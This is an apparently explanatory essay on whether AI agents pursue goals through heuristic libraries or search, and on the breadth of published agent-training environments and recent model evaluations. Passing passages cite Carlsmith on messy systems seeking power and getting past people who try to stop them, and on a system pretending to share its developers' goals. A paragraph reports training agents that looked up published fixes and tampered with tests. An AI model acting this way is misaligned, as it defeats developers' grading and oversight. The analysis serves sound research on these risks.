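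Most of those sequences are useless in any given building, so the robot needs a selector to choose between them. A random selector could need millions of attempts. The selector could instead be another table. If the best next skill depends only on the robot's current situation and the address, then 1,000 kinds of situation and 1,000 addresses require a million entries, which is feasible. But if it depends on everything that has happened so far, the table again becomes far too large. A selector could also use inner search over whole skills, predicting where each sequence would lead and comparing the results.

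If the selector reliably finds sequences that work for unfamiliar addresses and obstacles, the robot has general steering, whatever mechanism the selector uses. The skills are then what this general ability uses, not an alternative to it. If the selector works only for combinations that appeared in training, adding a thousand more skills may greatly increase the number of possible sequences without making the robot much more general.

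The number of skills is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do. A better test gives the system tasks that require new sequences of skills it already has. The agents in the CrossEnv experiments passed a somewhat similar test when they improved on new combinations of familiar environments. But if a door needs a keycard and none of the robot's 50 skills involves keycards, even a perfect selector can't find a sequence that opens it, and the robot has to work out a new skill.

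### Are heuristics enough for realistic tasks?

In 2019, a commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argued that heuristics alone are enough for any level of performance. The post had suggested that a network would probably have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. The commenter thought a very large bundle of heuristics could do it instead, given a big enough network and, say, all the computing power in the world. If a network did learn to search, the commenter expected that a larger network given the same training would not.

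A co-author of the post replied with the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search program. The co-author believed that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman. He or she suspected that the network did some searching internally, and would have to search more to match the full program. Researchers have since found look-ahead in the network of a similar program, Leela. This supports the suspicion, but doesn't test the prediction that a larger network would manage without look-ahead.

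The commenter accepted that adding a search program to any bundle of heuristics would improve it, and the co-author accepted that heuristics alone can do fairly well even in a diverse environment. The co-author thought much of their remaining disagreement was about what counts as performing well.

Another reader offered the hash game described earlier as a counterexample, and the commenter replied that the claim was only about realistic tasks. When someone suggested machine learning as a realistic task that seems to need search, the commenter answered that humans learn reasonably well without searching, at least under a strict definition of search. The commenter also wondered whether a network could learn the hash game, since it could in principle memorise the right moves. But the game's hash function, SHA-256, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, so the table of moves would again be impossibly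 large.

One participant described watching a child play logic puzzles. When the child started a new game, she tried moves at random and took back the ones that failed. With practice she recognised solutions earlier, sometimes immediately. When the puzzles became harder or changed in kind, she went back to trial and error. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. Heuristics may be enough for a realistic task once a system has had enough practice, and search may become useful again whenever the task changes. How much a system could do with heuristics alone would then depend on how often it faces something new.

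The commenter also cared about the answer because, if heuristics are enough, training might produce systems that can apply broad abilities to new kinds of task but have no single objective that explains what they do. The commenter thought such systems could be more dangerous than ones with a clear objective, because their goals might change, but could also be safer.

### Messy goals

Joe Carlsmith describes much the same possibility in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so the same machinery can be redirected by changing the goal. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate. Carlsmith treats this as a matter of degree and places humans in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, often on the first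 try, but may also reach for a biscuit when they pass the jar, without having decided to.

According to Carlsmith, pressure to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about how to achieve goals, while pressure to act quickly in a limited range of environments favours heuristics. For example, a bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, but the same rules would work badly in the cryptocurrency market. Every real system has limited resources and has met a limited range of environments, so Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI to remain messy to some extent.

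A messy system is less robust than a clean one, but it can still seek power. Carlsmith cites humans as evidence. A person can take over a company or a country without having a single fixed goal or good judgement in every setting. A library of heuristics could therefore pose a risk without being equivalent to a perfect planner, as long as it works well enough in the situations that matter, such as getting past people trying to stop it.

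Some dangers are less likely when an AI system's values and abilities are mixed together. Carlsmith compares two equally able workers on a factory farm, one who loves the work and one who is an animal rights advocate and wants to donate the wages. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because the feelings that motivate the donations also interfere with handling the animals. Similarly, such a system might perform worse in training if it only pretended to share its developers' goals, and training might then select against it.

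### What competence reveals about the environment

Even a messy library must contain information about how actions change the environment if it handles enough different goals. This follows from the theorem of Richens and colleagues discussed earlier, which makes no assumptions about the agent's mechanism or training and so applies to lookup tables too. The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and unchanging rules, where an agent can get from any state to any other. It requires the agent to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to n subgoals, a condition called a regret bound. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

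In the earlier example, the robot's choices between two goals revealed the probability p that a sticky door opens. One goal was for the door to open at most r times in n pushes, and the other was for it to open more than r times. The robot is about equally likely to achieve either goal when r is near the median number of openings, which is roughly p(n + 1) rounded down. A perfect robot switches goals near that value of r, so if it switches at r = 70 when n = 100, p must be about 0.7.

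An imperfect robot may change its choice in the wrong place, but the regret bound limits how wrong it can be. If δ is 0.1, the robot can choose a goal with a 48% chance of success over one with a 52% chance, because 48 is more than 90% of 52, but it can't choose a 40% chance over a 60% one. As n grows, the range of r in which the robot can choose wrongly becomes a smaller fraction of n, because the typical variation in the number of openings grows only with the square root of n. If δ is 0.9, the robot needs to succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent. With p = 0.7, its choice could then change about 6 pushes too early or too late when n is 100, and about 61 when n is 10,000, so the error in the estimate of p falls from 0.06 to 0.006. An agent can therefore fail often at long goals and still have to encode an accurate model.

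Rare events are an exception. Whether a door opens once in 200 pushes or once in 1,000, it most likely won't open in 100 pushes. A robot whose goals involve at most 100 pushes should make the same choices in both cases, so it doesn't need to encode the difference.

Short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next step, are also an exception. To open a door, a short-sighted robot only needs to know whether pushing or kicking is more likely to work. It should push whether the chances of success are 90% for pushing and 80% for kicking, or 2% and 1%, so we can't usefully narrow down either probability from its choices. With goals that involve many pushes, the best choice depends on the probabilities themselves.

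Real agents won't meet the regret bound for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely at some goals. But the model inferred from their choices still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

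Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, but only if δ is less than a half. Otherwise an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent. Its choices would then reveal nothing about the door.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler choices can be enough. Suppose a perfect robot can aim either for the door to open several times in a row or for it to stay shut once, where p is the probability that the door opens on each try. If the robot prefers three openings to one shut door, but one shut door to four openings, then p³ is at least 1 − p and p⁴ is at most 1 − p, so p is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

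The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the whole environment. In the proof, one optimal policy makes a single informed choice at the start and then moves at random, which works because, with unlimited time, it will eventually reach the door often enough. The robot can achieve its goal without any sign that it has done so, because the goal is about the door's actual state, not what the robot sees. If the goals were about observations, the agent might not need to know how the environment works. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

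Another kind of missing information is which environment the agent is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that has to work this out from experience. Suppose two buildings have a junction that looks identical, but the mail room is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot that does well in both must arrive at the junction with something different in its memory. The less reward it loses compared with the best policy, the less the two sets of possible memories can overlap. The minimum difference between them, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, is

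1 − η₁ − η₂, with η = ε / (ργᵗg) for each building

where ε is the most reward the robot loses compared with the best policy, ρ is the minimum chance that a good policy reaches the junction, γᵗ discounts rewards that come later, and g is the cost of a wrong turn. If ε is 0.05, ρ is 1, γᵗ is 0.8 and g is 0.5 in both buildings, each η is 0.125 and the difference is at least 0.75.

A library of heuristics could easily meet this requirement by storing a single label, such as "building A". Yamin and colleagues therefore add a stronger condition, that the agent's memory also contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of one-step test goals. Someone could then decode from that memory how the environment responds to actions nearby.

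### A model is neither a goal nor a search

The theorem doesn't show that an agent plans, because a library of heuristics could contain the same information without the agent using it to plan. An agent can also have an accurate model but use it badly, as Richens and colleagues point out.

The results also don't show what an agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal, because the agents in the theorem receive their goals from outside. A robot could use the same model to deliver parcels or to steal them.

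The results do narrow the gap between a library and a planner in one respect. If a library is competent at enough long goals, someone could extract its world model and use it in a planning program to pursue goals that the library couldn't. The library would already contain the information needed for general goal pursuit, though finding good plans with it could still take a lot of computation.

### Where the equivalence fails

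A real library of heuristics will match a planner in some situations and differ in others, most obviously in new situations. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argues that a system that searches can adapt its actions to a new situation immediately, while a system that only follows heuristics needs more training first. A commenter objected that search works well only if the system can correctly identify its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. For example, a robot that plans with a model that doesn't include water may drive into a flooded corridor, while a robot with the rule "stop when the wheels slip" would do better.

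A library of heuristics can also behave differently from a general goal pursuer when the goal is new. Suppose a library has a good rule for getting between any two rooms in a building, so it can handle any delivery to one room. If someone asks for the shortest round of eight rooms, this rule doesn't determine which of the 40,320 possible orders to follow. Going to the nearest remaining room each time often produces a reasonable round, so a library that did this might only waste some time. It would fail more seriously if one room stayed locked until a parcel had been delivered to another, because the nearest room might then be locked.

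The difference is likely to matter most against opponents who adapt. Suppose a library fails in one situation in 1,000. In ordinary use, it loses about one parcel in 1,000, but a thief who discovers one of those situations can recreate it every day. Block's machine has a similar weakness. McDermott notes that judges who compared their conversations might discover that the same table produced them all. A planner has weaknesses too, but it can change its route after the first theft if it can predict what the thief will do. A library can include rules for varying the route, but the thief can look for whatever those rules leave unchanged. Developers can add a new rule after each theft, but this works only if they can retrain the library faster than the thief finds new gaps.

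## Are current agent training environments varied enough?

Developers can fill the gaps in a library of heuristics only by training on more kinds of situation. The developers that publish details train agents on tens or hundreds of thousands of tasks, but these tasks follow far fewer sets of rules, and most involve software or office work done through text. This training is probably too narrow to produce general steering on its own. The newest models still do well in some unfamiliar environments, but the reason is unclear because their developers disclose so little about training.

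### What developers publish

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) lists six training domains for a model with 106 billion parameters. Five are sets of problems, with 21,200 in maths, 8,600 in programming, 29,300 in science, 11,600 in logic and 2,200 that require web searches. The logic problems come from 29 kinds of puzzle and game, including Sudoku and Minesweeper. In the sixth, the agent repairs real software, for which the team stored more than 20,000 ready-to-run copies of software projects.

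Other developers generate environments automatically. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a program that takes a description of a domain and writes more than 60 software tools for it, along with the databases they use. To make an environment, the program picks a sequence of tools that works, fills in the databases, and writes a task that this sequence can solve. It then adds other tools only if everything they depend on is already in place, because a broken tool could make a correct solution fail. The program produced over 10,000 environments, each with at least 20 tools, across more than 20 domains.

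Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes building coding tasks from 102 million proposed changes to public software projects. About 4.87 million of these had been accepted, came with tests, and addressed a reported problem. An AI agent tried to build a working copy of each project, and the developers kept a task only if the tests failed before the human programmer's change and passed after it. This left 265,617 tasks from 94,044 projects, or 5.5% of the 4.87 million. For other kinds of tool use, such as booking travel or managing stock, the company generated just over 150 environments with 130,000 tasks, and added some that people had designed.

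The Chinese company MiniMax (2026) drew on a wider range of material for its M2 models, including software projects, questions from a programmers' forum, lists of occupations and financial spreadsheets. It also turned one software fix into several tasks, such as repairing extra bugs or writing a test that detects the original bug. A program can grade such a test, because a correct one fails on the original code and passes on the fixed code. But in the office and research tasks, the models learned partly by copying stronger models, so some of the variety came through imitation rather than rewards for results.

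The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That description doesn't reveal how many environments the company used, what they covered or how it graded performance in them. Without knowing which kinds of task the company left out, outsiders can't tell whether a test environment was new to the model.

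### What laboratories buy

Much of what is known about the closed laboratories comes from their suppliers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI, drawn from environment companies and from newer and leading AI laboratories. The environments they describe include copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, which financial professionals use to look up data. Typical tasks are finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates and summarising revenue by region.

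Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

The purchases are concentrated in a few areas. Maths and programming came first, and office work done in business software is now growing quickly. One founder said laboratories look for work that is valuable and easy to measure, which office tasks usually are. A researcher wanted tasks that are "similar to each other and leverage common skills". Overlapping tasks make learning easier, but variety then grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

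Interviewees worried most about reward hacking. Microsoft AI found agents searching the internet and the project's stored history for the published fix, and tampering with the tests. It restricted internet access, deleted later versions of each project and restored the test files before grading, but some ways of tampering remained hard to block.

Poor quality is another common problem. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to build buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking the quality of their work. In a set of a thousand cheap environments, many may therefore teach an agent nothing.

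### Why the counts mislead

Developers count environments differently. According to Barber and Denain, one copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a programming task often has its own environment. A developer with 1,000 programming environments may therefore have fewer tasks than one with copies of ten websites. Meituan treats each generated environment as a single task. The 32,000 environments mentioned in its report are the number that could run at once.

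MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) reports that the company trained its M2.5 model with over a hundred thousand scaffolds (the software around the model, called a harness in earlier sections) and environments. It also reports hundreds of scaffold types and thousands of tool-calling formats. These counts are still large, but they are much closer than the hundred thousand to the number of different things an agent had to learn.

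| Model | Large count | Smaller count |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | about 73,000 problems, plus software repairs | 6 domains |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | over 10,000 environments | over 20 domains |
| MiniMax M2.5 | over 100,000 scaffolds and environments | hundreds of scaffold types |
| MAI-Thinking-1, software | 265,617 tasks | 2 common tools |
| MAI-Thinking-1, other tool use | 130,000 tasks | over 150 generated environments |

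The smaller counts can understate variety. MAI-Thinking-1 had two common tools for software tasks, one for running commands and one for editing files, but an agent can do almost anything on a computer by running commands. Repairing a database and repairing a video game may also require quite different knowledge, even with the same tools. Effective breadth probably lies between the two columns, but nobody has measured it for any of these models.

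### More attempts, more tasks or new rules

In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that developers call "scaling environments": collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with new rules. For the delivery robot, these would mean repeating yesterday's delivery, delivering to a new address, and working in a building where the doors need keycards. They argue that only environments with new rules train an agent to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves.

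By this standard, most of Microsoft's 265,617 software tasks are new tasks rather than new sets of rules, because the same commands work in much the same way in every project. Two Meituan environments in the same domain have different rules if they offer different tools, but those tools come from the same set of about 60. Rewriting the text on a website doesn't change the available actions or their effects, so it adds no new rules.

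To measure how much two environments E and E′ differ, Zhang and colleagues propose

d(E, E′) = sup D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

where z is the record of what an agent observes, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, and π is its policy. P gives the probability of each possible record, D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and "sup" means using the policy that makes this difference largest. Suppose two buildings are identical except that a door opens on 90% of pushes in one and 60% in the other. If D is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two buildings give to any event, the distance is 0.3 after one push and 0.45 after two. If two environments run on different code but always look and respond the same, it is 0.

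This distance helps find duplicates, but it doesn't measure effective breadth. Repainting a blue carpet red gives the maximum distance of 1, because one glance is enough to tell the buildings apart, yet a robot that plans routes needs no new behaviour. Sending the robot to two addresses in the same building gives a distance of 0, even though simple policies would need a different route for each.

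Zhang and colleagues also suggest measuring how much an agent's score changes when the rules change. They average the sizes of the changes, ignoring direction, so gains and losses can't cancel out. If a robot scores 80 in its home building and 90, 70 and 40 in three others, the changes are 10, 10 and 40, and the average is 20. This measure is more relevant, but a building that is harder for every robot also produces a large change. A fair test would compare the robot with one trained in the new building.

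In an experiment of roughly this kind, Meituan trained its model with and without "noise", meaning unclear user requests and tools that sometimes failed or returned incomplete results. The table shows how many points reinforcement learning added to each version's score on two tests of tool use.

| Training | VitaBench | VitaBench with noise | τ²-Bench | τ²-Bench with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
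| Without noise | 18.6 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| With noise | 19.3 | 14.2 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

Without noise in training, only about 40% of the improvement carried over to the noisy tests. With noise, about three-quarters carried over on one test and nearly nine-tenths on the other. Unreliable tools don't increase the number of environments or domains, but they require an agent to notice failures and try something else, which is an important part of general steering. The developers chose the kinds of noise in training and probably used similar kinds in the tests, so these results don't show how the model would cope with other kinds of problems.

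### What most environments have in common

An agent can come to depend on any feature that all its training environments share, as the agents that ran past the coin did. The published training sets have several such features in common.

In current training environments, the agent mostly reads and writes text. Even when it works on a copy of a website, it often receives a structured description of the page instead of an image, although some environments use screenshots. Much of the work involves software, partly because public software projects supply both the problems and the tests. There is far less material for physical work, negotiation or managing people.

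Episodes are also short compared with many human projects. Senghaas and colleagues stopped software agents after 200 turns. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that a typical advanced task in August 2025 took about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), and expected this to reach 500,000 within a year. Barber and Denain also found growing demand for longer tasks. But Microsoft AI gives the agent a fresh copy of the environment for each task and destroys it afterwards. This makes training safer and easier to reproduce, but the agent never has to deal with the results of a bad decision it made the week before.

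Nearly all the grading is automatic. Programs run tests, compare answers or check a database, and language models grade what programs can't. Developers therefore tend to choose tasks whose success can be checked in these ways. Training with a small number of graders could also favour motives tied to grading (see the section on reward-seeking).

Finally, almost every training task is one the agent can already solve occasionally, because it can't learn from a task it always fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. An agent with a 3% success rate has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but with a 0.1% success rate the chance is only 6%. Developers therefore have good reason to leave out tasks very unlike anything the model can do, although these might add the most variety. An agent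 trained this way also gets little practice at recognising that a task is impossible.

### Fewer, richer tasks or many cheap ones

Developers with a limited budget have to choose between better tasks and more tasks, and Erdil and colleagues argue for better ones. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments for sale, so it benefits if laboratories agree.

Their argument starts from the cost of computing. They assume that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, and that a laboratory uses the task in five training runs. The computing then costs

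0.5 × $15 × 64 × 5 = $2,400 per task

A laboratory that pays $100 for a task will spend another $2,400 running it, so a poor task wastes far more money than it saves. If running costs are the same for every task, a laboratory with $10 million for tasks and computing together can afford 4,000 tasks at $100 each or about 2,270 at $2,000 each. Paying 20 times as much per task reduces the number by only 43%, so the expensive tasks are the better choice if each is worth at least 1.76 cheap ones.

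This calculation depends on the cost of computing. At the August 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens per attempt, the computing would cost $480 per task, and an expensive task would have to be worth more than four cheap ones. The $15 price is what customers paid for tokens from one commercial model, so it measures the laboratory's loss only if customers would otherwise have bought the computing. Barber and Denain report prices of mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, somewhat lower than the few thousand dollars that Erdil and colleagues predicted.

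Higher quality can mean that a task requires more skills or that it is harder to cheat on. A carefully designed simulation of running an online shop might require planning, negotiation and recovery from mistakes, so it could add more effective breadth than a hundred small repair tasks. But a designer could also spend $2,000 making one small repair task impossible to cheat on, which would improve the training signal without adding much variety.

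The best argument for mass generation is that people can't write enough environments by hand to cover all the ways rules can change. A program can change one rule at a time, such as the available tools or the feedback, and repeat the same change exactly. Zhang and colleagues value this because it helps show what an agent has failed to learn. They accept that careful human design is often the fastest way to get high-quality tests, and that adding tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under one set of rules. They also discuss the objection that agents may learn quirks that exist in artificial environments but not on real platforms.

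Earlier experiments give some support to both sides. Zeng and colleagues got better transfer with each larger set of environments, while Bai and colleagues got better results from 18 well-chosen harnesses than from 243 with the same amount of training. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Microsoft's process, for example, generates millions of candidates and discards about 95% of them, and its tasks have realistic quirks because programmers wrote the original software for their own purposes. This method's main weakness is that it works best in software, where the tests already exist.

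### Recent models in unfamiliar settings

Tests of the newest models could show whether current training is varied enough, regardless of how many environments it includes. But a success has at least three possible explanations. The model may have a general ability to pursue goals, it may have learned something relevant in pretraining, or its developer may have trained it in similar environments without disclosing it. Failures can also have causes other than narrow training, such as poor visual perception.

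Controlling a robot is very different from office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, after some practice episodes. In November 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. This is good evidence that a language model's skills can extend to an unfamiliar body.

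How well language models can operate robots depends on the controls they are given. In July 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. The language model then has to decide where to go and what to pick up, which is closer to the planning it does in text. The models may also have encountered robot control in training. The Decoder describes CaP-X, a project by Nvidia and three universities that used rewards from physics simulations to train language models to write robot-control programs. OpenAI could have done something similar.

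ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation more directly. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan, as we would expect from a general procedure that learns in context.

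OpenAI reports an overall score of 99.9% for the model, but the software vendor MindStudio says it scored only 62.7% with the standard harness. If that figure is right, much of the model's success depended on the software around it. Anyone can play ARC-AGI-3 games online, so a developer could also train a model on thousands of similar ones. Even then, the model would have learned to discover unfamiliar rules, though perhaps only in small, turn-based worlds where every action has a clear effect.

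Researchers also test for gaps in what models can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of groups.

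If a model got 97% of answers right and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain groups of questions. We would expect this pattern from either a library of heuristics with a few gaps or a general reasoner with weak visual perception, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

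The comparison with people is also limited, because Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants. On the original questions, individual people got 90.8% right, less than the best models scored on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Each question needs only one reply, without tools, so the test provides little evidence about how well models recover from obstacles.

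Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports how six models did on longer tasks from the group's own research and operations. No model did any task as well as Epoch AI would expect from an employee. Graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two have similar scores on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and reuse existing ideas.

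These failures are informative because they occur in reading, writing and analysis on a computer, the kind of work developers train for most. A model that rarely improves on its first attempt lacks part of general steering even on familiar work. One explanation is that automatic graders reward an answer once it passes, so training gives the model little reason to keep improving it. But Epoch AI's standard is high, and its tasks come from a single organisation. Some of the shortfall may also reflect poor judgement about which findings matter, and more varied environments might not fix that.
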